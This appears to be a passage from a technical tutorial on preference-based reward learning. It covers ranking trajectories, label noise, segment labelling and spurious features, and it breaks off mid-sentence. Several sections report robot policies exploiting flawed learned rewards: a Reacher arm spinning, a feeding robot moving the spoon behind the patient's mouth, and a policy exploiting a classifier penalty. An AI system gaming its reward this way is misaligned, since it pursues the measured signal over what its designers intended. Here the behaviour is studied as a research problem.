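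**Pairing a video with the wrong instruction** turns a success into a failure. For example, a recording of a robot putting a cup in the sink becomes a failure if the instruction is to open the drawer. This forces the model to use the instruction, since the same video can now succeed or fail depending on the words. But if the scene contains no drawer, the model can reject the pair just by checking which objects are visible. "Put the cup beside the sink" is a harder and more useful alternative. Random instructions can also produce false labels. The same recording satisfies "pick up the cup", so it would be wrong to label that pair a failure.

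These constructions can turn 10,000 recordings into tens of thousands of artificial failures without more robot time. Nobody has to rank the failures, because the method of construction determines their labels. The failures also cover every object and room in the original collection, whereas policy rollouts would need a working robot in each of those places.

Reversed videos can be unrealistic. In a reversed video of pouring, water rises out of the glass into the jug, and in one of a robot dropping a toy into a box, the toy leaps up into the gripper. No robot will ever cause either motion, so a model that learns to spot them has learned little about failure. Reversal is much more realistic for a drawer, because opening it backwards looks like closing it.

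Even the convincing examples leave out the most common kind of real mistake, in which the robot does almost everything right. For example, it closes its gripper just beside the handle and pulls at nothing, or puts the cup on the edge of the shelf, where it tips over a second later. Such an attempt looks like a success until the moment it fails. A reversed video undoes real progress, a shortened one stops before the end, and a mismatched one shows competent work on another task, so none of them shows an attempt that goes through every step of the task but still fails.

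A policy trained on the learned reward will produce near misses if they score well. It makes sense, then, to keep the failed attempts that demonstrators would otherwise delete and to add failures from a partly trained policy, even if there are only a few hundred. Artificial failures can then provide variety in objects and instructions, while the real ones provide the near misses.

### Ranking trajectories that never happened

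Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues replace the recordings shown to the labeller with short lists of feature totals that describe imagined outcomes. They call this method Experience-free Autonomous Reward Specification (EARS). In a task about pandemic rules, one list might combine few critical cases with a long, strict lockdown, and the other more cases with looser rules.

The features come from a structured conversation between two language models. One plays a stakeholder in the task and the other a facilitator. They agree on a small set of measurable objectives, write a short program to compute each one, and guess its lowest and highest possible total over an episode. EARS then draws each total at random from its range. It generates many candidate pairs, picks the one for which the current reward is most uncertain, collects a label, and repeats. The two sides of a pair differ in at most two features,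 which should make them easier to compare.

With error-free labels, EARS measures uncertainty by finding the smallest and largest return gaps that any remaining reward assigns to the pair. If both gaps have the same sign, every remaining reward ranks the pair the same way and the pair scores zero, even if the size of the gap varies widely. In the two-feature example, after the three proportional runs and the robot that stands still, (20, 20) against (10, 10) scores zero. Comparing (10, 0) with (7, 7) gives gaps from −1.4 to 7.1 for weight vectors of length 1, so that pair is worth labelling.

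This procedure solves the problem of correlated features almost by definition, because EARS draws each feature's total separately and its comparisons can test a trade-off between any two features. If every feature has the same range and the two features that differ in each comparison are chosen at random, all the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ are equal, so the comparisons cover every direction.

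The researchers tested EARS on pandemic rules, insulin doses and motorway traffic, with two true rewards for each. They measured the Kendall correlation between the learned and true rankings of 500 real trajectories. With 2,000 noisy labels, the correlation was 0.73 and 0.94 for the two pandemic rewards and 0.74 and 0.71 for the two insulin rewards. A correlation of 0.74 means the learned reward orders about 87% of pairs correctly.

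The choice of features was crucial. When EARS drew imagined values for the simulator's raw measurements instead of the designed features, the correlations for insulin fell to 0.44 and 0.07. The researchers explain that many of the raw measurements are irrelevant to any objective. The reward estimate is very uncertain for these measurements, so the selection rule keeps choosing comparisons about them.

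EARS mostly matched or beat the two competing methods that learned from checkpoint data. This shows that the whole EARS procedure can compete with checkpoint data, but not that imagined trajectories are better than real ones, because the methods also differed in other ways. EARS selected its comparisons, while the other two received random pairs. It also fitted a weighted sum of a few designed features, while the other two fitted neural networks to the simulator's measurements. A fair test would compare imagined totals with recorded totals using the same features, model and selection rule.

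The evaluation also leaves out the main risk, which is that a learned reward could rank the test trajectories well and still give a high score to some strange behaviour that a new policy would discover. All 500 test trajectories came from checkpoints of an agent trained on the true reward, so they show ordinary stages of improvement. The researchers did not train policies on the learned rewards, because training in these simulators takes a lot of compute.

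No person labelled the imagined pairs either. Many of them are physically impossible, such as a pandemic with no restrictions and no infections, and the researchers leave open whether people can judge such outcomes sensibly. A person would also need more than five and a half hours to label 2,000 comparisons at ten seconds each. The researchers did try replacing the labeller with a language model given a written description of the goals. With a realistic description, the correlation for the first insulin reward was 0.85, compared with 0.27 when a language model wrote the reward directly from the same text. On the first traffic reward, however, EARS did worse than having a language model write the reward directly.

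Imagined totals also can't reveal an objective that nobody thought of. If the conversation never mentions motor noise, no list will include it, and the learned reward won't account for it. A person who watches a real recording may notice that the robot is too loud and mark it down, even if the dataset's builder never considered noise. An EARS user could therefore watch a handful of real or simulated rollouts before fixing the features.

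## Turning ranked trajectories into training pairs

The Bradley–Terry loss works on pairs, so training on a ranking requires converting it into pairs first. Even a short ranking produces many pairs, but they contain less information than their number suggests. Cutting the trajectories into segments also makes some of the labels wrong.

### Counting pairs

A strict ranking of $N$ trajectories gives $N(N-1)/2$ pairs, so the 12 Atari playthroughs used for T-REX give 66. The 4,750 pairs in D-REX's robot experiments come from 190 pairs of noise levels, each with 25 pairs of rollouts.

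These pairs aren't independent evidence. There are about 479 million ways to order 12 trajectories, so a full ranking provides at most 28.8 bits of information, while 66 independent yes-or-no answers could provide 66. The D-REX pairs provide even less independent evidence, because all 4,750 labels follow from the single assumption that more noise produces worse trajectories.

Mistakes multiply in the same way. Each of the 12 playthroughs appears in 11 pairs, so a person who ranks the best one last creates 11 wrong labels, a sixth of the total. If the best playthrough is the only one with some irrelevant object on screen, its 11 pairs will be misleading evidence that the object is good.

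The overlap also makes it easy to overestimate a reward network's accuracy. For D-REX on Atari, Brown and colleagues made 40,000 segment pairs per game and held out 20% of the data to decide when to stop training. If they split the pairs at random, segments from the same rollouts appeared in both the training and held-out sets, and a network could score well by recognising rollouts from training. Holding out whole trajectories prevents this. With 12 trajectories, holding out 3 leaves 36 trajectory pairs for training and 30 that include at least one held-out trajectory.

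Labelling every possible pair is rarely necessary. Bewley and colleagues compared 1,000 pairs from 200 trajectories in their aircraft simulations, about 5% of the 19,900 possible pairs. Using more comparisons improved performance little, and using a quarter as many caused no major drop.

### Cutting trajectories into segments

T-REX gets more training examples from each ranking by comparing segments of trajectories. It picks two trajectories, cuts a segment of the same length from each, and labels the one from the higher-ranked trajectory as better. Brown and colleagues used 5,000 random pairs of 50-step segments for each simulated robot. For most Atari games, they used 6,000 pairs of segments with 50 to 100 observations, each a stack of four frames. Nine robot trajectories form only 36 pairs, so each pair of trajectories produced about 139 segment pairs on average.

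Besides being more numerous than full trajectories, segments can be cut to equal lengths, so the network can't fit the rankings by giving every step the same reward. Their shorter sums also keep small differences in reward from pushing the loss close to zero. Suppose the network scores one trajectory 0.01 higher per step. Over 1,000 steps the gap is 10, which gives the correct label a probability of 0.99995 and leaves almost nothing to learn. Over 50 steps the gap is 0.5 and the probability is 0.62, so the network can still learn from the pair.

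The drawback is that a segment gets its label from the whole trajectory, even if the segment itself was unusually good or bad. Suppose two robots make the following progress in four steps.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better trajectory | 1 | 1 | 9 | 9 | 20 |
| Worse trajectory | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 18 |

One-step segments give 16 possible pairs. The better robot's first two steps are worse than every step of the worse robot, so 8 of the 16 labels are wrong. With two-step segments, the errors fall to 3 of 9 labels, and another 2 pairs are tied, but with three-step segments half the labels are wrong again (2 of 4).

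On Atari, Brown and colleagues reduced this problem by requiring the segment from the better trajectory to start no earlier than the segment from the worse one. In the example, 10 pairs satisfy this rule, and only 3 of them have wrong labels. T-REX draws the worse segment first, which makes late segments of the better trajectory more common. If every permitted starting point is equally likely in each draw, about 21% of the sampled labels are wrong.

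Brown and colleagues found that the rule worked better than choosing segments at random. They suggest that it avoids comparing a late part of a bad game with an early part of a good one, and that it encourages rewards that rise as the player progresses. Such rewards suit Breakout, where a screen with fewer bricks usually means a better position.

However, the rule assumes that good trajectories pull ahead late. If the better robot's progress were 9, 9, 1, 1, the rule would make 7 of the 10 labels wrong, compared with 8 of 16 without it. The rule also links the better label to anything that changes with time. For trajectories of equal length, the worse segment starts halfway through the permitted range on average and the better one three quarters of the way through, so a slowly darkening sky could be mistaken for a sign of good play.

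### When to use whole trajectories

A policy trained on a reward learned from segments scored no points on the racing game Enduro, so Brown and colleagues instead used 2,000 pairs of full trajectories. To keep the trajectories manageable, they dropped up to five frames from the start and then kept only every third, fourth, fifth or sixth frame. This gives up to 24 slightly different versions of each recording, all of which still show the whole race.

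They don't explain why segments failed. Perhaps a short stretch of road looks much the same in a good race and a bad one, and the difference only becomes clear over many overtakings.

Whole trajectories are also safer when a single event decides the outcome. If one step in the middle of a 1,000-step attempt determines success, a random 50-step segment includes it about 5% of the time, so in roughly 90% of segment pairs, neither segment shows the event that explains the label. These pairs teach the network nothing useful, and they may train it to predict the label from some unrelated difference between the segments.

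### Close pairs and ties

Inherited labels are least reliable when the trajectories are similar in quality. Suppose 50-step segments from two robots cover 50 and 55 metres on average, with a standard deviation of 10 metres each. If the distances are normally distributed, 36% of segment labels will be wrong. With averages of 50 and 100 metres, about 1 in 5,000 will be wrong.

Requiring a minimum gap in rank removes the pairs most likely to be mislabeled. If 12 trajectories must be at least three places apart, 45 of the 66 pairs remain. D-REX's minimum gap in noise level serves the same purpose. But close comparisons constrain the reward most tightly, so dropping them all loses useful information. One compromise is to use segments only for distant pairs and whole trajectories for close ones, since the ranking labels describe whole trajectories.

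Ties can help identify the reward when the two trajectories are very different. They are usually given a label of 0.5, which minimises the loss when both returns are equal. In the earlier example with distance and time upright, the true weights (2, 1) give both (10, 0) and (5, 10) a return of 20. An exact tie between those runs would fix the ratio of the weights at 2 to 1, which no single strict preference could do. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, leave ties out on the grounds that they add no signal for telling trajectories apart, but doing so here would discard that information about the weights.

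People often call two trajectories equal when they can't see the difference, so a tie in human rankings doesn't mean the two are exactly equally good. D-REX's ties are even weaker evidence of equal quality, since two rollouts with the same noise level can differ greatly.

### One long list or many separate pairs

Asking people to compare every pair of segments takes many queries. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2024) introduces LiRE, which needs fewer because it builds a ranked list by binary insertion. A person compares each new segment with one in the middle of the list, then with one in the middle of the remaining half, until the segment's place is found. If the person judges it equal to a segment on the list, it joins that segment's group. LiRE then trains on every pair from the list, labeling pairs within the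 same group 0.5.

The table shows what about 570 answers can buy if there are no ties.

| Method | Segments seen | Training pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Separate pairs | 1,146 | 573 |
| 22 lists of 10 | 220 | 990 |
| One list of 100 | 100 | 4,950 |

A ranked list produces more pairs but covers less behaviour. Choi and colleagues argue that a list also shows how strong preferences are. If C beats B and B beats A, C is further ahead of A than of B, whereas two unrelated pairs don't show which gap is larger. The researchers acknowledge that using one list reduces variety, and offer a version with several shorter lists.

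In the researchers' tests, LiRE beat earlier methods on most of the simulated-robot tasks, and using more of this information about strength improved its performance. But LiRE also changes the preference formula. It divides one return by the sum of the two, without the exponentials, so with returns of 3 and 5, the probability of preferring the trajectory with the higher return is 0.63 instead of 0.88. Some of LiRE's advantage may therefore come from the new formula rather than the list.

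One might expect a loss for whole rankings to work better than pairs, since it doesn't count dependent comparisons as separate evidence. The Plackett–Luce model provides such a loss. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, first the best trajectory, then the best of the rest:

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2 \succ \dots \succ \tau_N)=\prod_{i=1}^{N-1}\frac{e^{\hat J(\tau_i)}}{\sum_{k=i}^{N}e^{\hat J(\tau_k)}}.$$

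Yet Choi and colleagues found that the pairwise loss did better in most cases. Dependence between pairs makes the number of pairs less trustworthy, but it apparently isn't a reason to avoid training on them.

A ranked list also requires consistent preferences. Someone may see no difference between speeds of 1.0 and 1.1 metres per second, or between 1.1 and 1.2, but still notice that 1.2 is faster than 1.0. No grouping fits all three answers. One mistake can also affect more pairs in a list than when pairs are labelled separately. Suppose a new segment is better than all 63 in a list. If the labeller wrongly ranks it below the middle segment, it ends up below 32 segments that it should rank above. This mistake is unlikely because the comparison is easy. Mistakes are more common between segments of similar quality, where they affect only a few pairs.

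### Hiding the score

Brown and colleagues masked the score and the number of lives on the Atari screens, because a network could use them to infer the ranking without learning anything about play. For the same reason, they masked the number of enemy ships left in Beam Rider, the race position in Enduro, the diver count and oxygen meter in Seaquest, and the power level and inventory in Hero.

Masking by hand is easy to get wrong. In Enduro, the mask covered only the bottom half of the dashboard, and the paper's visualisation shows the reward network responding somewhat to the odometer. The odometer rises with distance, so part of the learned reward may have come from its reading. Masking too much also causes problems. In Seaquest, a submarine that runs out of oxygen is lost, but if the oxygen meter is masked, the network can't lower the reward as the oxygen runs down.

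Recordings of real robots can have the same problem. A clock in the corner of a video reveals the ranking when recordings are ranked by time, and a lamp that lights up on success reveals the outcome. A useful check before training is whether a person could guess the ranking from the edges of the picture alone.

### Averaging several reward networks

For the robots, T-REX averages five reward networks trained on different random segment pairs, and D-REX averages three. T-REX first divides each network's output by its standard deviation so that a network with a larger scale doesn't dominate the average.

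If the errors of five networks were independent, averaging their outputs would reduce the standard deviation of the error by 55%. But all five learn from the same ranking, and if their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the reduction is only 8%. Averaging reduces errors from random sampling and initialization, but it can't correct errors caused by a misranked trajectory or a spurious feature that all the networks have learned.

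### How much label noise T-REX tolerates

Brown and colleagues tested how well T-REX handles wrong rankings on Hopper, using the nine worst trajectories. They started from the true order, repeatedly swapped neighbours at random, and counted how many of the 36 pairs ended up reversed. Averaged over nine runs at each noise level, T-REX tolerated up to about 15% wrong pairs, or roughly five of the 36.

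Swapping neighbours adds only mild noise, because it mostly reverses pairs of similar quality. Most of the errors in Bewley and colleagues' experiments were also on close pairs, and both neural networks and decision trees tolerated an error rate of about 20% before performance dropped significantly. Neither result shows that a learner would tolerate the same share of errors on easy pairs. Rajaram and colleagues point out that a wrong label affects the Bradley–Terry loss most when the gap in learned return is large. At a gap of 5, one wrong label produces as large a gradient as 148 correct ones.

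In a more realistic test, Brown and colleagues showed pairs of Atari videos to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, with a short description of each game's goal. They collected six answers per pair and used the most common one. They dropped pairs if the vote was tied or "Not Sure" won, which left 54 to 59 of the 66 pairs. For comparison, the table also includes earlier results for T-REX with the true ranking and for the constant reward from the D-REX experiments.

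| Game | Correct labels | Best demonstration | T-REX, crowd labels | T-REX, true ranking | Reward of 1 per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 88.1% | 32 | 253 | 221 | 68.9 |
| Space Invaders | 84.7% | 600 | 1,005 | 1,033 | 624 |
| Seaquest | 80.4% | 600 | 655 | 747 | 1 |
| Pong | 79.6% | −6 | −13 | −2 | −5.3 |
| Hero | 77.6% | 13,235 | 2.5 | 0 | not tested |
| Q\*bert | 75.9% | 800 | 66,082 | 32,346 | 17,074 |
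| Beam Rider | 63.0% | 1,332 | 3,457 | 3,336 | 5,584 |
| Enduro | 58.6% | 84 | 0.03 | 587 | 0 |

With crowd labels, T-REX beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games, again using the best of three seeds. These wins are limited evidence that T-REX tolerates wrong labels, because a reward of 1 per step, which needs no labels, also beats the best demonstration in four of those five games. On Beam Rider, where more than a third of the labels were wrong, this constant reward beats T-REX.

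T-REX succeeded convincingly on Breakout and Space Invaders, where it scored far more than the constant reward, and to a lesser extent on Seaquest. These three games had the most accurate labels, with 12% to 20% wrong. Pong's labels were almost as accurate as Seaquest's, yet its policy did much worse than with the true ranking. On Enduro, where 24 of 58 labels were wrong, learning failed completely. So the crowd experiment agrees fairly well with the Hopper test, and gives little reason to expect success with a third of the labels wrong.

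Brown and colleagues expect these accuracies to be a lower bound, because the workers hadn't played the demonstrations themselves and some may have clicked at random. People who know the task may well do better.

### Random errors average out, patterned errors don't

If each label has an independent probability $q$ of being wrong, most labels are still correct on average as long as $q$ is below 50%. The errors multiply the signal by $1-2q$, so reaching the same precision as with error-free labels takes about $1/(1-2q)^2$ times as many comparisons. That is about twice as many when $q$ is 15% and 25 times as many when $q$ is 40%.

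*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports a consistent result. Random draws from the Bradley–Terry model changed 33.6% of its 300,000 comparison labels, yet the scaling trend its theory predicts persisted, with a slightly looser fit. The paper suggests that noisy labels just need more samples to average out. Cutting 6,000 segment pairs from a ranking of 12 trajectories doesn't average out the noise, because the pairs repeat the same 66 labels, including the wrong ones.

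Errors in real labels also tend to follow patterns. Li and colleagues simulated labellers who make more mistakes when two trajectories are similar or have almost equal learned rewards. They tested these labellers on three simulated robots, with 10% to 40% of the labels wrong. RIME, a method meant to detect and remove wrong labels, did much worse under some of these patterns than under random errors. In most settings, methods without such a filter did better than RIME.

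A likely reason is that this kind of filter flags labels that contradict the network's predictions, and those predictions are unreliable on close pairs. Some of the simulated labellers make more mistakes than real people would, though. One version reverses the label for every pair in the most uncertain group, while a person who couldn't tell the difference would still be right about half the time.

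The errors that segments inherit also follow patterns. In the four-step example, every wrong label involved the better robot's slow start. A learner trained on thousands of such pairs would learn that slow starts are good, rather than averaging out the mistake.

Rajaram and colleagues developed SARA, which learns one summary of all the preferred trajectories and another of all the rejected ones, instead of fitting pairs. The reward for new behaviour is its similarity to the preferred summary, so a few mislabelled trajectories have little influence. They compared SARA with Preference Transformer, which uses the Bradley–Terry loss, after reversing some of the human labels. These are the results on recordings of a two-legged robot, Walker2d, that mix medium and expert behaviour.

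| Labels reversed | 0% | 10% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference Transformer: correlation with true reward | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.11 | −0.14 |
| Preference Transformer: policy score | 109.7 | 109.9 | 109.4 | 93.7 |
| SARA: correlation with true reward | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.51 |
| SARA: policy score | 108.4 | 108.7 | 108.4 | 109.0 |

With 20% of labels reversed, Preference Transformer's learned reward had almost no correlation with the true reward, but its policy scored as well as before. For policies trained on fixed datasets, including this one, a high score is weak evidence of an accurate reward, so policy scores can overstate how well a method's learned reward tolerates label noise.

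SARA's policies scored 5.5 points higher on average than Preference Transformer's over 24 combinations of task and error rate. A simple filter that discarded up to 30% of the pairs, those with the highest loss, raised Preference Transformer's average by only about 0.6 points. But SARA is less attractive for extrapolation. Its reward is highest for behaviour that resembles the preferred recordings, so there is no obvious reason why behaviour better than all of them would get a higher reward.

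People may also be judging something other than the benchmark's reward. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* found that human labels contradicted the true reward in 60% and 55% of pairs on two datasets of a simulated hand holding a pen. Random guessing would contradict it in about 50%. The paper calls this noise, but some of it may be a real difference between what people wanted and what the reward measures, which more labels of the same kind would not reduce.

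Anyone collecting rankings can estimate the error rate by having two people label some of the same pairs. If each errs independently with probability $q$, they disagree on a fraction $2q(1-q)$ of the pairs. The 25% disagreement that Rajaram and colleagues cite from earlier work would then mean that each person is wrong about 15% of the time, which is the limit of what T-REX tolerated on Hopper. If both people make the same mistakes, the true error rate is higher than this estimate.

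## How the mix of trajectories changes the learned reward

A learned reward can be badly wrong even when every label is correct. If a spurious feature correlates with the ranking throughout the dataset, the network can use it to fit the comparisons, and a policy trained on that reward will pursue the spurious feature. Several research groups have measured this effect in simulation, where they controlled the true reward and the composition of the dataset.

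### Accurate on comparisons, useless for training

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) used three main tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm must move its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a patient's mouth, and in Itch Scratching, it scratches a spot on the patient's arm without pressing too hard. The reward network's inputs included the information the true reward depends on, plus distractor features that are not used to compute it. In Reacher, 8 of the 13 inputs were distractors, such as the joints' angles and turning speeds.

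To produce trajectories, the researchers trained an expert policy on the true reward and added noise at six levels, from none to fully random. They ranked the trajectories by true return instead of by noise level, so the labels contained no errors. Sets of 40, 120 and 324 trajectories gave 780, 7,140 and 52,326 pairs, and the test set contained 1,770 pairs from 60 separate trajectories. They then trained a policy on each learned reward for 1 million steps. The table shows averages over three runs.

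| Task | Training pairs | Test pairs ordered correctly | Policy success, learned reward | Policy success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 780 | 93.9% | 4% | 83% |
| Reacher | 7,140 | 96.2% | 5% | 83% |
| Reacher | 52,326 | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 780 | 89.1% | 6% | 99% |
| Feeding | 7,140 | 96.0% | 44% | 99% |
| Feeding | 52,326 | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch Scratching | 780 | 86.9% | 0% | 97% |
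| Itch Scratching | 7,140 | 91.8% | 0.3% | 97% |
| Itch Scratching | 52,326 | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97% |

The learned reward, rather than weak policy training, explains these failures. On Reacher with the largest dataset, reinforcement learning found a policy that scored 45.0 under the learned reward, compared with only 3.4 for a policy trained on the true reward. Under the true reward, however, the new policy's return was −42.7, worse than the other policy's −5.6.

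The Reacher arm folded up and spun, and the feeding robot moved the spoon towards the patient's head and even behind it. Almost all the recorded trajectories approached the mouth from the front, so the network had learned to reduce the signed distance to the mouth instead of the absolute distance. If $d$ is the spoon's distance in front of the mouth in metres, the rewards $-d$ and $-|d|$ are identical while $d$ is positive, so comparing trajectories that stay in front of the mouth cannot distinguish them. But when the spoon is 20 centimetres behind the mouth, $-|d|$ gives a reward of $-0.2$ while $-d$ gives $+0.2$, which is higher than the reward of 0 at the mouth.

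### Why the test pairs missed it

The test trajectories came from the same noisy expert as the training trajectories, so both sets lacked the same behaviour. Many of the test pairs were probably also easy to order. If ten of the 60 trajectories came from each noise level, 1,000 of the 1,770 pairs differ in noise by 0.4 or more, and a reward that roughly separates skilled from unskilled movement is enough to order most of those.

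A spurious feature can have so small a weight that it hardly affects how the learned reward ranks test trajectories, and still dominate the behavior of the trained policy. Suppose a learned reward for Reacher equals minus the distance to the target plus 0.02 times the arm's speed (the numbers are invented). If average speeds in the dataset differ by at most 3, the speed term changes the difference in average reward per step by at most 0.06, so it can reverse only pairs whose average distances differ by less than that. But a policy that spins the arm at a speed of 50 gains 1 per step from the speed term, more than the 0.3 it loses by staying 0.3 from the target. Tien and colleagues found this pattern on Reacher, where fast movement was slightly correlated with high reward in the training data and the trained policy reached speeds that the data did not contain.

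When two learned rewards both have high test accuracy, the difference in accuracy is a poor guide to which is better. In one of Tien and colleagues' experiments, models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse policies than models that had 98.5% accuracy and were trained on less data.

### More comparisons need counterexamples

Increasing the number of comparisons 67-fold, from 780 to 52,326 pairs, helped a lot on Feeding but barely on the other two tasks. The number of trajectories also rose eightfold, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more comparisons from that of a little more variety. It does show that the main fault can remain even after adding many more comparisons and trajectories from the same source.

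A separate test on Half Cheetah gave better results. With the two larger datasets, the learned reward roughly aligned with the true one, although policies trained on it still underperformed. The researchers attributed the better alignment to the task's simplicity, because the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the network received as an input.

In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) built six small grid-world tasks with deliberate spurious features. In three of them, an agent walks to a goal while carrying a glass of water, which ripples when the agent moves and settles when it stops. A good recording ends with the agent standing still at the goal, so calm water correlates with success. An agent trained with a network that rewards calm water will stop anywhere. In the other three, the spurious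 feature is the goal's position or colour, which follows a fixed pattern 90% of the time in training but varies freely in the test.

The researchers took trajectories from three policy checkpoints (almost random, intermediate and expert) and limited low-scoring ones to 10% of the dataset, to imitate settings where serious failures are too costly to record often. Ordinary training on random pairs improved with more comparisons. With 900, some runs still learned the wrong goal. With 1,500, results varied no more between runs than those of the researchers' own method, which used 300.

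More comparisons can help here because some trajectories in the dataset break the correlation. If a share $q$ of trajectories do so, a random pair includes at least one of them with probability $1-(1-q)^2$. Among 300 random pairs, an average of 57 do when $q$ is 10%, and about 6 when it is 1%. When $q$ is zero, no pair includes one however many comparisons are collected, so the only remedy is to add different trajectories or another kind of information.

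### Both ends of the quality range

Tien and colleagues used trajectories that ranged in quality from random to expert, and the learned rewards still failed. A wide range is therefore not sufficient, but some evidence suggests that leaving out either the worst or the best trajectories does harm.

The evidence for comparing bad trajectories with each other comes from a simulated labeller who skipped any pair in which both trajectories scored below a threshold. The reward model's test accuracy was at least as high as with complete labels, but the trained policy did far worse. A new policy produces a lot of bad behaviour while it learns, so it needs a reward that ranks bad behaviours correctly. Skipping pairs also reduced the number of comparisons, which may explain some of the drop in performance.

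In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) built datasets for a robot arm that pushes or lifts a puck. They noticed that when most trajectories were poor, the arm rarely got near the goal, and the reasons for preferring one trajectory to another became much less varied. For example, a rater can't prefer a cleaner placement if no recording gets as far as placing the puck. So for each task they recorded 400 trajectories from a competent policy with various amounts of noise, but only 100 with random actions, 100 from a policy set up for a different starting position and 100 from a policy for a different task. They give no figures for how much this affected the learned reward.

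The method used to vary trajectory quality may matter less. When Tien and colleagues replaced noise injection with policy checkpoints on Reacher, noise injection did about as well as the checkpoints or slightly better. Both methods use policies trained on the true reward, so neither is likely to produce much fast spinning.

### Repairs that worked and repairs that didn't

Removing distractor features was the most effective fix on Reacher. As the researchers removed them step by step, performance improved almost in proportion. This is the closest their study comes to testing independence between features, since a network can't exploit a correlation with an input it doesn't receive. Removing features didn't bring a similar improvement on Feeding, where the true reward depends partly on the signed distance that misled the network.

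Removing inputs is also risky when one doesn't know which ones matter. In another Feeding experiment, a policy trained on the learned reward succeeded 97% of the time when the reward network received all the relevant features, but 4% when the researchers hid those describing the food. In the second case, the robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy trained on the true reward still succeeded 99% of the time without observing those features, so hiding them harmed the learned reward rather than the policy's ability to do the task.

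Itch Scratching needed a different fix. Scratching requires touching the right place, moving since the last contact and limiting the force, all at once. The network received the measurements for each condition but did not learn to combine them, even from the largest dataset. Adding an input that recorded whether a scratch had just occurred greatly improved the policy. For a complicated task, designing one good feature may take less work than collecting thousands more comparisons.

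Larger reward networks mostly didn't help. They gave steady improvements only on Feeding with the largest dataset, and they tended to make policies worse on small datasets.

Tien and colleagues also tried to keep the policy near the recorded behaviour by subtracting from its reward an estimate of how far it had strayed. A trained classifier produced this estimate, and the policy apparently learned to exploit the classifier as well, so the results got worse.

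The most worrying negative result is that success remained poor even when Tien and colleagues updated the reward with live data. They sampled ten trajectories from the latest policy, compared them with each other and with the old ones, updated the reward and the policy, and repeated this 50 times. This should have supplied low-ranked examples of whatever the policy was exploiting. The result counts against the earlier suggestion to build a dataset in two rounds, although that plan trains the final policy from scratch, whereas these runs kept adjusting a policy and a reward that had already gone wrong. Tien and colleagues also call the test preliminary. Still, anyone who uses two rounds should check the second policy as carefully as the first.

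### The same number of answers, arranged differently

Chen and colleagues also use their grid-world tasks to compare their method, Information-Guided Preference Chain (IMPEC), with ordinary training on random pairs, giving both the same number of answers. On the simpler tasks, IMPEC uses 150 of its 300 answers on random pairs and the other 150 to place selected trajectories in a single ranked list, from which it derives further pairs. It selects the trajectories whose position in the list should reveal most about the reward. The table shows average true returns over five runs, and the last column gives the paper's p-value for IMPEC beating random pairs.

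| Task | Random pairs | Pairs chosen by information gain | IMPEC | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty room | 12.9 | 7.3 | 18.1 | 0.10 |
| Moving obstacles | 7.2 | 5.3 | 11.8 | 0.09 |
| Lava | 8.7 | 13.3 | 17.7 | 0.08 |
| Lava, goal moved | 3.5 | 3.6 | 7.2 | 0.01 |
| Fetch a key | 10.6 | 9.9 | 11.5 | 0.26 |
| Go to a door | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 0.37 |

The averages depend mostly on how many runs learned the spurious goal. In a larger test with 25 runs per method, 2 runs failed with IMPEC and 6 with random pairs. The paper gives a p-value of 0.082 for this difference, and Fisher's exact test on the same counts gives about 0.12, so IMPEC's advantage is plausible but uncertain. IMPEC failed in 3 runs without the derived pairs, which suggests that those pairs contributed little, and in 6 runs without the ranked list, as many as with random pairs.

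On the lava task with a moving goal, 600 answers covered 405 different trajectories under IMPEC and 538 under random pairing. But IMPEC's dataset had 791 comparisons among its trajectories, while the random one had 594, and its central cluster linked more of the scattered trajectories. So with a fixed number of answers, connecting trajectories may help more than adding new ones. However, IMPEC's labels contained little noise, and ranked lists are sensitive to wrong answers.

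The moving-obstacles task partly tested the effect of accidental variety. Obstacles sometimes block the agent in the middle of the room, where the water settles even though the agent hasn't reached the goal. The researchers expected this to help the network learn that calm water isn't the aim. But average returns were lower than in the empty room for both random pairs and IMPEC, perhaps because obstacles also make the task harder.

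### Mixing tasks and asking for reasons

Hwang and colleagues examined the extreme case in which two features, here size and colour, are perfectly correlated within each task. A robot arm has to pick up, push, place or pull the larger of two cubes. In the training data, the larger cube is always red for picking and pulling, and always blue for pushing and placing. Each comparison pairs a trajectory that moves the larger cube with one that moves the smaller. The test swaps the colours, so a reward that depends only on colour ranks every test pair incorrectly.

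The next table shows the share of colour-swapped pairs that each reward ordered correctly from camera images. Every task had 500 training comparisons.

| Task | Trained on that task alone | Trained on all four tasks | All four tasks, with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick | 17% | 53% | 96% |
| Push | 61% | 87% | 100% |
| Place | 46% | 83% | 100% |
| Pull | 5% | 59% | 98% |

The middle column used the ordinary preference loss, so the improvement over training on one task came only from adding tasks. Adding them also quadrupled the total number of comparisons, but that probably isn't the main reason for the improvement. In a related experiment with two tasks and numerical inputs instead of images, increasing the comparisons per task from 200 to 2,000 improved the ordinary method only slightly. Pushing and placing helped because they contradict the colour rule that fits picking and pulling.

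Contradictory tasks don't always help this much. In another experiment, the background colour was correlated with good behaviour in one task and with bad behaviour in the other. Training on both tasks raised accuracy on colour-swapped tests from 23% to 37% for the first task and from 11% to 23% for the second, but both results are still worse than guessing. One likely reason is that the network also receives a description of the task, so it can learn a separate colour rule for each.

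In the last column, each preference comes with a reason, which was "the cube is larger" throughout. A language model turns the reason into a vector $u$ and the task description into a vector $v$. The network turns each trajectory into a vector $z$, and the reward is $z^\top v$. The method, called ReCouPLe, splits $z$ into a part along the reason and a remainder:

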